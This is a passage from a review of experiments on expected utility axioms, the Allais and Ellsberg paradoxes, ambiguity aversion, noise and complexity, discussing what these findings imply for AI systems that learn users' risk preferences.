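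Each person could have a different record for each axiom, so the researchers also classified people by their overall record. They could classify just under half of the 237 participants. Of those, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% violated at least one but only by mistake, and 52% violated at least one on purpose and made no mistakes. These groups are about 11%, 11% and 23% of all participants, so the 52% figure doesn't mean that half of all people reject the axioms. The remaining 55% had mixed or unclear records, for example because they corrected one violation and defended another.

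The Bonn results differ from Nielsen and Rehbeck's partly because Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had first endorsed an axiom. When the Bonn researchers did the same, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom.

| Axiom | Intentional share, all participants | Intentional share, only those who first endorsed the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
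| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck's method measures what people do when their choices conflict with a rule they wanted to follow. The Bonn method also measures how many violators wanted to follow the rule at all, and often they didn't. In the Bonn study, only 40% of participants endorsed branch independence and 54% endorsed consistency, compared with more than 80% for every axiom in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. Leaving out the control axioms may have lowered the Bonn figures. The Bonn descriptions of the axioms were also more detailed, which may have made them harder to follow.

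The way the screen displayed the gambles mattered less to this result. Another 112 people saw only each gamble's prizes and probabilities, the format Nielsen and Rehbeck had used, and most of the clear violations still counted as intentional. The exception was dominance, which nobody violated in this format, whereas 52% had violated it at least once when the prizes were matched to tickets. The plain list hides the possible regret, but it also makes the better gamble much easier to spot. Some people who seemed to violate dominance on purpose may just have found the ticket display hard to read.

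The label "intentional" is open to a similar doubt for the other axioms. A participant might not understand branch independence, decline to let it choose for them, violate it without noticing and then change nothing at the revision stage. The Bonn method would count this violation as intentional, because it counts a violation as a mistake only if the participant endorses the axiom and corrects the violation. A tired participant who turned the axiom down, violated it and changed nothing would get the same label.

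The paper addresses this problem, noting that people changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the intentional cases, compared with 3% of the mistakes. Those who dropped an axiom during revision were clearly not just leaving their earlier answers in place. But in most of the intentional cases, the person had rejected the axiom at the start and never reconsidered, which fits both a considered rejection and a lack of interest. The 70% is best read as an upper estimate of the share of clear violations that people would defend.

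### Different attitudes to the axiom and to risk

People who all accept the sure-thing principle can disagree about which gambles to take, since they can comply by choosing the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. Humphrey and Kruse's 86 final compliers may therefore still differ about how much risk is worth taking.

People can obey every expected utility axiom and still disagree about what a gamble is worth. Suppose three such people are offered an even chance of receiving $10,000 or $90,000. The first, whose utility is proportional to the amount of money, would value the gamble at its average payout of $50,000. The second, whose utility is the square root of the amount, would value it at $40,000, because its expected utility is (100 + 300)/2 = 200, the same as the utility of a sure $40,000. The third, whose utility is the logarithm of the amount, would value it at only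 $30,000. No argument about consistency would bring them closer together. If they were offered a sure $35,000 instead, the first two should keep the gamble and the third should take the money.

A system that helped its users remove every violation of the axioms would still have to learn each user's attitude to risk. The retirement experiment by Benjamin and colleagues suggests that the two tasks are largely separate, because students became much more consistent without any clear change in their average risk aversion.

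People who violate expected utility also do so in different ways. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) had people choose between gambles of the kind that produce both of Allais's effects. They found that people's choices were influenced both by distorted probabilities and by how the payoffs of the two options lined up. Their statistical model sorted people into three types, with 38% in the type that prospect theory describes best. The participants hadn't heard any arguments about their choices, so the study can't show how much they would still differ after a discussion. But it does suggest that one set of probability weights would misdescribe most of the people whose choices an AI system has to explain.

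Disagreement about independence may also affect everyday choices less than the Allais problems suggest. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility together for each person. For the vast majority of people, departures from independence were small compared with departures from more basic requirements, such as having a consistent ranking and preferring gambles that dominate. Experimenters write Allais problems to expose violations of independence, so those problems are a poor guide to how often such violations matter elsewhere. For many users, dealing with plain inconsistency, which few people defend, may improve a preference learner more than settling whether the user accepts Savage's principle.

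### The same person on another day

A person can also disagree with their own earlier answers. The best evidence on how this affects preference learners comes from moral choices, which are quite different from gambles over one's own money. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight features, including the years of life the patient would gain, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

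The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that people would be less likely to remember them. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and much less consistent when the features were more evenly balanced.

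Keswani and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Each person's models differed more when the sessions were further apart, although this trend was weak. Many people gradually put more weight on the feature they already considered most important. Others kept using a wide range of features but changed how much weight they gave each one. Models trained on a single person's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

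A learner shouldn't treat all of these changes as noise. Someone who comes to rely on one feature may be tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have worked out what matters most after seeing many cases. The learner should probably ignore the change in the first case and adopt it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that learners can't tell the two apart from choices alone and need people's reasons as well. A slow answer doesn't guarantee a settled view either. People who took longer on average made somewhat less stable choices, perhaps because they found the decisions harder.

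The percentages from this study shouldn't be applied to financial gambles, because the participants made hypothetical decisions about strangers and heard no arguments between sessions. But Benjamin and colleagues found that their students' choices about risk could be unstable too, even after the students had revised them. If a user accepts the sure-thing principle on Monday and rejects it on Thursday, the learner shouldn't treat either answer as the user's considered view.

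### What a learner can assume

No single corrected set of preferences fits everyone. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, 28 of the 60 people who violated the principle at first still violated it after hearing Savage's argument, and 33 of the 87 who complied at first stopped complying after reading one argument against it. A learner therefore can't assume that every violator would comply after hearing Savage's argument, or that everyone who complies at first has a settled commitment to the principle.

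People's first answers did not predict their final answers well. Of those who complied with the principle at first, 62% complied at the end, compared with 53% of those who had first violated it. A learner that predicted no change for anyone would have been correct for 82 of the 147 people, while one that predicted compliance for everyone would have been correct for 86. Each person read only the argument against their first answer, so first answers might have been more informative if everyone had read both arguments.

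Compliance was 59% both before and after the arguments, but 65 people, or 44%, had moved into or out of compliance. A developer who looked only at the totals would miss these changes and conclude that the arguments had no effect.

The final compliance rate also depends on whom the system questions. Suppose that people it doesn't question keep their original answers. If it had shown Savage's argument only to the violators, 119 of the 147 people, or 81%, would have ended up complying. If it had instead shown Allais's argument only to the compliers, 54 people, or 37%, would have. Many designers would choose the first procedure, because only a violation looks like something to fix. But the high rate of compliance would then come partly from never testing the people who already followed the axiom.

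A learner can avoid that bias by giving every user the arguments on both sides, whatever they chose at first. It should also store each person's answers separately and allow for uncertainty in them. In the kidney study, a language model trained on everyone's answers together made more errors than models trained on each individual's answers, even for the most stable participants. The pooled model was GPT-2, a very old model that worked differently from the individual ones, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. For a decision about someone's savings, a system could reasonably start with what similar people chose after reading both arguments, but it should give that starting point little weight once the user has answered the same question consistently on several days.

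## Does ambiguity aversion survive explanation?

Ambiguity aversion often weakens when people learn how it can cost them money, but it rarely disappears. How much remains depends on the content of the explanation and on whether people have a practical way to avoid the unknown odds.

Ellsberg choices need separate treatment because they mix beliefs with values. In the Allais problems everyone knows the odds, but a person who refuses to bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn may suspect that someone has rigged it, have miscalculated, or dislike betting without knowing the odds. Ellsberg thought that many reasonable people made these choices deliberately and did not want to follow Savage's axioms.

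Some of the aversion seems to come from suspicion that the bet is rigged. In *Ambiguity Attitudes*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2012) had 272 students bet $10 on the colour of a slip drawn from an envelope. Each envelope held 36 slips, with a stated number of red ones and an unknown mixture of green and blue. Because the students could bet on any colour, nobody could have rigged the envelope against them in advance. Only 8% were ambiguity averse, meaning they bet on red even when fewer than a third of the slips were red. When another 132 students had to choose between red and one colour named by the experimenters, about 24% were averse.

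### Raiffa's coin flip

Suppose one urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and another holds 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw a ball from each urn, and a person can win $10 by betting on white, green or yellow. Many people choose white, the only bet with known odds. In a 1961 reply to Ellsberg, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued against this choice because flipping a coin to decide between green and yellow gives a 50% chance of winning, compared with 49% for white.

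1. The person plans to flip a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails.
2. If the ball from the unknown urn is green, the person wins on heads, which has a 50% chance.
3. If the ball is yellow, the person wins on tails, which also has a 50% chance.
4. The ball must be green or yellow, so the plan wins half the time whatever the urn contains.
5. White wins only 49% of the time, so a person who wants the $10 should prefer the coin.

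If g is the share of green balls, the chance of winning is ½g + ½(1 − g) = ½, whatever g is. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, betting on black or yellow by coin flip also wins one time in three, the same as a bet on red.

The argument's weak point is that the person must stick to the plan. If the coin lands heads, they hold a bet on green, with the unknown odds they wanted to avoid, and may be tempted to switch to white or flip again. Raiffa's argument therefore shows that white is worse than the coin plan, but not that it is worse than betting on green. Under most theories of ambiguity aversion, choosing white is a mistake if somebody offers to carry out the coin plan, but is permissible otherwise.

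### What people choose after an explanation

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested the argument on students in California, using these two urns. Each student made one choice. Some could choose only white, green or yellow, while others could also choose the coin bet, in which another participant flipped the coin after the draw. Some students first watched a video of Raiffa's calculation. Others watched that video and a second one, which pointed out that nobody can state the odds once the coin has landed. Students without the coin option heard about an imaginary coin instead.

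| Videos | Chose white, no coin option | Chose white, coin option | Chose the coin bet, coin option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Raiffa's argument | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Both arguments | 58% | 23% | 55% |

With the coin option, fewer students chose white after hearing both arguments. Without it, the share choosing white rose from 45% to 58% when students heard both arguments, which is consistent with ambiguity aversion but not with expected utility. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that people who understand the problem better find ambiguity aversion appealing. The evidence is fairly weak, since the groups had only 44 to 60 members and the rise could be due to chance. When students heard only Raiffa's argument, the share fell to 27%, so the result depends on which arguments people hear.

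The gap between 58% and 23% is too large to be chance, although the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. It suggests that many people who avoid unknown odds will accept a hedge if someone else carries it out. Even so, 23% took a 49% chance over a 50% chance after hearing both arguments. This cost them only ten cents on average, so they may not have cared much.

Mistakes were more expensive in an experiment that Jia, Furlong and colleagues (2020) reported in *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion*. They analysed 119 people's choices between a 50% chance of $5 and a bet that paid up to $65 on a partly hidden bag of red and blue chips. Each colour won in half of the trials with a given bag, and the researchers paid for one trial picked at random. Like Raiffa's coin, this gave the hidden bag a 50% chance of winning whatever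 it contained. Anyone who wanted more money should have chosen the hidden bag whenever it paid more than $5.

Participants did so 70% of the time at first. The researchers then explained the calculation and told them they would do better by always taking the larger prize. Afterwards, people who had worked through the calculation themselves chose the hidden bag 85% of the time, compared with 82% for people who had only watched it. A group that learned about an unrelated statistical error showed no improvement.

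Some of the remaining shortfall comes from errors that people also make when they know the odds, not from ambiguity aversion. Jia and colleagues used each person's choices between known gambles to estimate how often that person would have taken the same bets at a known 50%. Measured against that estimate, the shortfall fell from 23 to 9 percentage points in the group that did the calculation and from 22 to 12 in the group that watched.

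It is unclear how many participants were persuaded by the reasoning. Those who could explain the paradox better afterwards did not change their choices more than the others did. Both groups also took more risks when they knew the odds, by about six percentage points, though the lesson gave them no reason to. Some may just have followed the advice to go for the larger prize, in which case their new choices are weak evidence of what they would want after reflection.

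Charness and colleagues gave students no lesson, but paired them and let them discuss their bets before choosing again. In pairs where one student was averse to ambiguity and the other neutral, nine averse students became neutral and ten neutral students became averse. In pairs where one student preferred unknown odds and the other was neutral, 22 of those who preferred unknown odds became neutral and nine neutral students came to prefer unknown odds. If ambiguity aversion were an obvious mistake, the neutral students should have persuaded more of their averse partners too, although they may not have known Raiffa's argument.

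### Misunderstanding or dislike?

Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, looked for aversion to a bet in which the unknown odds could only help. One urn had 50 red and 50 blue balls, while the other had 100 red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. In the main bet, someone draws a ball from the unknown urn, puts it back and draws again, and the participant wins $3 if the colours match. If r is the share of red balls, the chance of winning is

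r² + (1 − r)² = ½ + 2(r − ½)²

which is never below one half. An urn that is one-third red gives a 5/9 chance.

The researchers asked 708 Americans how much money each bet was worth to them. About 55% placed a higher value on a single draw from the known urn, which had a 50% chance of winning, than on the two-ball bet on the unknown urn. The average values were $1.18 for the single draw and $1.01 for the two-ball bet.

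To see whether people understood the two-ball bet, Jabarian and Lazarus asked 179 participants to value versions that limited the number of red balls in the urn. The average valuation was $0.99 for 40 to 60 red balls, $1.32 for 60 to 100, and $2.08 for 95 to 100. These participants evidently recognised that an uneven urn was better, yet they preferred the simple bet as strongly as everyone else did. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity itself, even when it can't reduce their chances.

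The test of understanding leaves some doubt about whether participants understood the bet. A person told that at least 95 balls are red can see that two reds are likely without realising that an uneven urn also helps when nobody knows which colour is more common. Participants may also have imagined the two balls coming from separately filled urns, which would remove the guarantee of at least 50%. They valued a bet of that kind almost the same as the two-ball bet, so the experiment could not rule this out. Complexity also lowered valuations. Two draws from the known urn match exactly half the time, but people valued that bet at only about $1.10, so roughly half of the 17-cent gap appeared without any unknown odds.

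A smaller experiment shows how easily people miss a hedge. In Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, 27 people planned whether to bet on white, green or yellow after each possible result of two preliminary draws from the unknown urn, with the first ball put back before the second draw. If the draws showed one green and one yellow ball, 17 of the 27 would bet on white whichever colour came first. But the two orders are equally likely whatever the urn contains, so the order works like a fair coin. Betting on green after one order and yellow after the other wins half the time, compared with 49% for white. Even someone who cares only about the worst case should prefer this plan, so these choices are hard to defend as a considered dislike of ambiguity.

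Stronger evidence of a real dislike of ambiguity comes from people who are good with probabilities. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* (Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti) compared 84 actuaries at a professional congress with 125 students. Everyone chose a colour to bet on and put a cash value on bets with different decks of cards. The table shows how much less they valued a bet on each deck than a bet on one known to be half red and half black.

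| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be 25% red or 75% red | 2% | 14% |
| All red or all black, with unknown odds | 12% | 13% |
| Unknown mixture of red and black | 19% | 19% |

The deck in the top row has an overall 50% chance of producing either colour. The actuaries treated it almost like the ordinary half-and-half deck, so they could evidently combine probabilities, while the students valued it considerably less. Both groups disliked the unknown mixture equally. The actuaries also avoided the deck in the middle row, even though it is simple to understand. Difficulty with complex odds therefore explains part of the students' aversion but little of the actuaries'. However, nobody showed the actuaries Raiffa's argument, and some may have carried over a professional habit of charging more for risks they can't measure.

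The experiments seem to conflict partly because they test different choices. In the two-ball bet and in Jia and colleagues' experiment, the unknown option gives at least a 50% chance whatever the urn or bag contains. A person who turns it down for a known 50% chance of a smaller prize is probably making a mistake, unless avoiding unknown odds is worth the money to them. A single bet on an unknown urn has no such guarantee, and the actuaries' choices suggest that people can dislike it even when they understand it. A learner should therefore check whether a hedge was available before it treats ambiguity aversion as an error.

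An AI system should also be careful about how it asks people about their preferences, because the ambiguity attitudes they show can depend on the method. In *What I Disbelieve* (2026), 6.4% of participants showed ambiguity aversion when they rated how strongly they disbelieved each outcome, compared with slightly more than half in a review of 40 earlier experiments. In *Ellsberg's Hidden Paradox*, Crockett, Izhakian and Jamison found much weaker attitudes to ambiguity with Ellsberg's three-colour urn than with his two urns.

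### When an AI knows the odds

When a user is unsure of the odds, an AI system may know them better and can share what it knows. It can't help this way with Allais choices, where the user is already told the odds. Suppose a user can apply for only one of two $1,000 grants. An established grant accepts 45% of applicants like the user, while a new one has published no figures. The user prefers the established grant. If the system finds reliable records showing that the new grant accepts 60% of similar applicants, it can tell the user, who may then switch.

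New information about the urn removes the ambiguity without correcting the user's attitude to it. The original choice was not improvable, because only new information changed it. The user may still avoid unknown odds next time, and a system that had recorded the switch as a corrected mistake would be wrong to override that choice. Raiffa's argument, by contrast, adds no information about the urn, so a change of mind after hearing it is better evidence of the user's attitude to ambiguity.

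The system's estimate helps only if it is well founded and the user has reason to trust it. An estimate based on five past applicants leaves the odds nearly as uncertain as before. None of these experiments had an AI supply the odds, so they don't show how people would respond to odds from one. A system could also carry out a coin plan for the user, who then wouldn't have to stick to it unaided. But the plan works only if the user can bet on either side, and few grant applicants can bet on their own rejection.

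### When the odds stay unknown

Calculation can remove the ambiguity in Raiffa's version of the urn problem, but many real decisions involve what the economist Frank Knight called unmeasurable uncertainty, where people have no sound basis for stating a probability. Suppose the system can only estimate that the new grant's acceptance rate is between 30% and 70%. A single-probability model might use the midpoint, 50%. A worst-case model evaluates each option using the lowest probability in the range.

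| Model | New grant | Established grant | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 50%, or $500 on average | 45%, or $450 | New |
| Worst case | 30%, or $300 on average | 45%, or $450 | Established |

The user's attitude to ordinary risk doesn't affect the choice, because both grants pay either $1,000 or nothing. On average, the worst-case choice earns $250 less than the single-probability choice if the true rate is 70%, and $150 more if it is 30%.

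A compromise is to give the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. The new grant's chance then counts as 0.3α + 0.7(1 − α), which is above 45% whenever α is below 0.625. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) estimated such weights for 154 people who divided money among three assets, two of which had unknown chances of paying out. The best-fitting values of α were mostly just above one half, the neutral point, so a system using them would choose the new grant. A pure worst-case model, with α equal to 1, would be much more cautious than most of these people. But no single model suited everyone. A single set of probabilities was the better fit for 45% of participants, and the weighted model was the better fit for 43%.

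A learner's model also affects what it infers from a choice. If the user picks the established grant, a single-probability learner concludes that the user puts the new grant's acceptance rate below 45%. A learner with the weighted model, taking the range as given, concludes that α is above 0.625. A learner can test which explanation is right by asking whether the user would prefer a 45% chance of $1,000 or $1,000 if the new grant would have rejected them. A user who thinks the acceptance rate is below 45% should bet on rejection, because they think its chance is above 55%. A user with α above 0.625 should again take the known 45%.

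The system can sometimes avoid choosing a model by narrowing the range of possible acceptance rates. If further research showed that the rate was between 48% and 60%, the new grant would be the better choice even under the worst-case model.

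## Do noise and complexity explain Allais choices?

Noise and complexity explain some Allais choices, but probably not all. Random error can make people who obey the expected utility axioms appear to violate them. However, when people face the same choices many times, researchers see more common ratio reversals than error alone should produce. Complexity may account for many of these reversals, but researchers dispute the main experiment behind that idea, and it did not include Allais's problems.

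### How noise can imitate the common ratio effect

Suppose a person who obeys expected utility but makes errors can choose between 16 Swiss francs for sure and an 80% chance of 21 francs. The person assigns a utility of 1 to 21 francs, 0.85 to 16 francs and 0 to nothing, so the sure sum has the higher expected utility, by 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05. If both chances are divided by four, the choice is between a 25% chance of 16 francs and a 20% chance of 21, and the difference shrinks to 0.2125 − 0.20 = 0.0125.

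If the noise parameter b in the Boltzmann formula is 20, the person takes the safer option 73% of the time in the first problem and 56% in the second. If errors in the two problems are independent, each pair of answers has the following probability:

| First problem | Second problem | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41% |
| Safe | Risky | 32% |
| Risky | Safe | 15% |
| Risky | Risky | 12% |

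Reversals in the Allais direction are twice as common as the opposite kind, although the person has no preference of that sort.

Noise has the opposite effect on someone who prefers the gamble. If 16 francs has a utility of only 0.75, safe choices rise from 27% in the first choice to 44% in the second, and the reverse pattern appears twice as often as the Allais pattern. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the prizes the experimenter picks. Blavatskyy and colleagues found the common ratio effect more often in experiments that scaled the chances down a lot and set the middle prize close to the top one. Noise would produce both results, since heavy scaling makes the second choice harder and a higher middle prize leads more people to prefer the safe option.

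In this model, noise alone never makes one person switch from mostly safe to mostly risky choices, but it can make the majority switch in a group with mixed preferences. Suppose 60 out of 100 people mildly prefer safety, choosing it 88% of the time in the first problem and 62% in the second, and the other 40 always gamble. The group's safe choices then fall from 53% to 37%, even though any axiom violations come only from noise.

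Even in a group with mixed preferences, errors can at most halve the rate of safe choices between the first problem and the second, because they can at most halve each person's rate. Someone who prefers the safer option still picks it at least half the time in the second problem. Someone who prefers the gamble picks the safer option at least as often in the second problem as in the first, because the smaller gap between the options leads to more errors. In Kahneman and Tversky's classic experiment, 80% took the safe option in the first problem and 35% in the second. That is below the limit of 40%, but chance could explain such a small difference.

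The argument so far assumes that people make a separate error in valuing each gamble. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a model in which people calculate perfectly but their utilities vary. If someone's utility for 16 francs is above 0.80 today, they will take the safer option in both problems, and if it falls below 0.80 tomorrow, they will gamble in both. The share of safe choices is then the same in each problem, so noise creates no common ratio effect. One argument for this model is that people in it never choose a dominated gamble, whereas separate errors can lead them to. But people do sometimes choose dominated gambles, and McGranaghan and colleagues found in their 2026 data that noise affected the scaled-down choice more than the original one. Both findings favour the model with separate errors.

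Violations of expected utility are almost impossible to detect with a test that allows for every possible kind of noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on people who followed prospect theory with some random error. A test that allowed for any mixture of expected utility maximisers, with any error rate up to one half, rejected expected utility in only 3 of them. Their own test, which checks whether the majority choice switches between the paired questions, rejected it in 9,727. Because the first test misses real violations and the second can wrongly reject expected utility for a group of maximisers with different preferences, more data of the same kind will not settle whether observed violations are real.

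### Asking for valuations instead

McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in their 2024 valuation study, which found no systematic common ratio preference. In such a task, a person first states the certain sum m that they consider as good as an 80% chance of 21 francs. They then state the m for which a 25% chance of m is as good as a 20% chance of 21 francs. Under expected utility, u(m) = 0.8·u(21) in both cases, so the two answers should match. Errors will move the answers up and down, but symmetrical errors should cancel out over many answers.

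The researchers also had participants make ordinary choices, and used these to show that noise can produce the common ratio effect in people who have no common ratio preference.

Errors in valuations need not cancel out, however. Suppose the utility of money is its square root, so that an 80% chance of $25 has an expected utility of 4 and is worth $16 for certain. If the person overestimates or underestimates that utility by 0.5 equally often, the stated sums will be 4.5² = $20.25 and 3.5² = $12.25, which average $16.25. If both chances are divided by four, the person instead states the prize that, at a 25% chance, would be as good as a 20% chance of $25. The gamble's utility is now only 1, so the same error of 0.5 has a much larger effect. The stated prizes become 6² = $36 and 2² = $4, which average $20. The two averages differ although the person obeys expected utility apart from these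 errors.

In this example the errors create a common ratio effect, so they would not explain why the valuations in 2024 showed none. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid proved that other errors, still symmetrical in utility, can produce any pair of average valuations. Researchers can avoid the distortion from averaging by counting how often the second valuation is higher than the first. Conclusions from that count can also be wrong if a person's errors in the two answers are related in certain ways.

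A 2026 study by McGranaghan and colleagues makes the disagreement look smaller. They collected valuations from 2,102 people for 20 combinations of probabilities. This time a common ratio preference appeared when they scaled the chances down a lot, for example to a tenth. It weakened as the scaling became milder and disappeared when the chances fell by half or less. Few earlier experiments had tested reductions that small, since about a third of them used Kahneman and Tversky's original probabilities.

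We should not expect the effect everywhere. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated the choices that one version of prospect theory predicts for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383 of them, about 10%, produced a common ratio reversal. In most of the rest, one option was so much better that distorting the probabilities did not change the choice.

The 2026 study also measured how noisy valuations are by having participants value some gambles twice. If the errors in the two answers are unrelated, whatever the answers have in common must come from preferences. By this method, preferences accounted for 31% of the variation in measured common ratio preference and noise for the rest. An AI system that asked a user for only one pair of valuations would therefore learn very little about whether that user has a common ratio preference.

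### Using response times to find true reversals

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues agree in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* that noise could explain the earlier choice data. To address this, they had 115 students at the University of Zurich choose between 18 pairs of gambles 11 times each, and timed all 198 choices. One pair was 16 francs for certain or an 80% chance of 21 francs. On average, students took the 16 francs 81% of the time. When the researchers divided both chances by four, to 25% and 20%, students chose the safer option 37% of the time.

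Repetition alone does not show what a person prefers. Suppose someone faces the same choice eleven times. The safe option seems better by 1 unit on eight trials, and the gamble seems better by 4 units on the other three. This person picks the safe option eight times, but on average the gamble seems better by (12 − 8)/11 = 0.36 units. Response times help because people decide faster when one option seems much better. This person would probably decide faster on the three trials where they chose the gamble.

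The researchers turned this into a condition. Let p(S) be the share of trials on which the person takes the safe option, and F(S, t) the share of those safe choices that take no longer than t seconds. Define p(R) and F(R, t) in the same way for the risky option. The person reveals a preference for the safe option if

p(S)·F(S, t) ≥ p(R)·F(R, t) for every t.

The condition holds if, whatever time limit one sets, the person makes at least as many safe choices as risky ones within it. The person in the example fails the condition, because a short limit would include the three quick gambles and none of the safe choices. In that case, the researchers draw no conclusion. If the three gambles had been the slowest choices, the condition would hold.

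Alós-Ferrer and colleagues rely on a theorem about models in which errors average zero and choices are faster when the utility gap is larger. Whenever the condition holds, every such model that fits the choices and response times must assign the safe option the higher utility. The models can otherwise have any utility function and any distribution of errors.

The condition revealed a preference in almost 90% of cases. A true reversal, in the researchers' sense, is a revealed preference for the sure sum in the first problem and for the gamble in the second. The paper gives percentages and test statistics, which imply these counts:

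| First problem | Chances divided by | People with both preferences revealed | Allais direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 francs, or 80% chance of 21 | 4 | 94 | 55 | 6 |
| 19 francs, or 72% chance of 27 | 4 | 95 | 59 | 8 |
| 11 francs, or 85% chance of 14 | 5 | 97 | 45 | 9 |

Between 46% and 62% of the people whose preferences the method could identify showed a common ratio reversal. The results were weaker for gambles like Allais's original problem. In two of the three sets of these gambles, more people revealed a preference for the risky option in the second problem than in the first (52% versus 37%, and 53% versus 34%). In the third set there was no real difference.

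The paper concludes that no model of noise can explain the reversals if people obey expected utility. This seems too strong for individuals, because the theorem treats choice frequencies and response times as known, whereas 11 trials only give estimates of them. The expected utility maximiser in the first example has a 95% chance of choosing the safe option on most of 11 trials in the first problem, but only a 66% chance in the second. Someone who looked only at the majority choice in each problem would therefore see an Allais reversal in this person 32% of the time, and the opposite reversal only 3% of the time. Response times filter out some of these false reversals but probably not all.

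The evidence for the group is better. Of the 94 people in the first row of the table, 86 revealed a preference for the sure sum. If the second problem had only confused these 86, at most about half should have seemed to prefer the gamble there, but 55 did. In the second row, 59 of 84 did. Neither figure is likely to be due to chance, though the third row's 45 of 83 is close to what confusion could produce. These experiments divided the chances by four or five, the same range in which McGranaghan and colleagues later found a preference in valuations, so the two teams' results are easier to reconcile than their papers' titles suggest.

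"True preferences" here means only that the reversals are not random. A person who misjudged an 80% chance the same way every time would still pass the response-time test, and a learner that averaged that person's answers would learn the misjudgement precisely.

### Mirrors without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for systematic errors of this kind by taking the risk out of gambles. He described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one gamble, 90 boxes hold $25 and 10 hold nothing, and the participant gets the contents of one box opened at random. The "mirror" of this gamble uses the same boxes but pays the average of all 100, which is $22.50 for certain. A person can have good reasons to value the gamble at less than $22.50, but valuing the mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake that costs money.

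In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 gambles and their 12 mirrors. People usually value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average of $2.50 and a 90% chance at less than $22.50, and they do the opposite for losses. Probability weighting became popular largely because it explains these valuations. Oprea found the same pattern for the mirrors, and it was roughly as strong. The people who showed it most for mirrors also tended to show it most for gambles. He concluded that much of what looks like probability weighting is mistakes people make because working out a gamble's value is difficult or laborious.

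Probability weighting can also explain Allais choices, so those choices may be mistakes too. But the link is indirect, because Oprea's tasks did not include a mirror of the common ratio problem. Such a mirror would offer a choice between $16 and the average of 100 boxes, 80 with $21 and 20 empty, which is $16.80. Oprea's results do not show how many people would wrongly take the $16.

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) argue in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* that the participants were simply confused. They found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct, while the median valuation of the gambles followed prospect theory. Simonsohn adds on the research methods blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a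 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among participants with no comprehension errors, 12% gave such answers.

Confusion can look like probability weighting. Suppose that people give the correct value four times out of five and otherwise pick a number at random between $0 and $25. Their average valuation of the mirror with ten full boxes will be 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, above the correct $2.50. For the mirror with 90 full boxes it will be $20.50, below the correct $22.50. Choices between two options avoid this problem because random answers only push the results towards an even split. In Wu's experiment with such choices, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were gambles, but he found no such difference for mirrors.

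In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answers that the questions were meant to train participants, not test them. Participants had to correct each mistake before going on, and the error rate for mirrors fell by more than half over the course of the questions. He also shows that the result holds among participants who made no errors on the questions when he uses averages instead of medians. Their mirror valuations still deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts, and their errors in valuing mirrors still predicted their valuations of gambles.

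Both sides describe the data correctly. The typical careful participant valued mirrors properly, but a sizeable minority did not, and most of their errors were in the same direction. Oprea reports that about three-quarters of all deviations fitted prospect theory. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since about 80% of the errors on gains would go in that direction if people picked numbers at random between $0 and $25. The correlation between answers on mirrors and gambles has a similar weakness, because people who answer one set carelessly will probably answer the other carelessly too. Oprea would count low effort as one of the effects of complexity. His critics regard it as a fault of this experiment, whose results they consider weak evidence about simpler ones.

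The careful participants are the most relevant for a learner. If at least half of them value a mirror correctly but still value the gamble differently, difficulty with averages is not the main reason for how they value gambles. Those valuations may still be unwise, but a system would need another reason to correct them.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can make the same errors with and without risk, but argues that attitudes to risk are still attitudes to risk even if they have the same causes as errors in riskless tasks. Kahneman and Tversky derived prospect theory from general principles of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature by comparison with what they are used to. They also expected the theory's departures from expected utility to lead to unacceptable consequences. Wakker thinks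 complexity helps to explain probability weighting but does not replace it.

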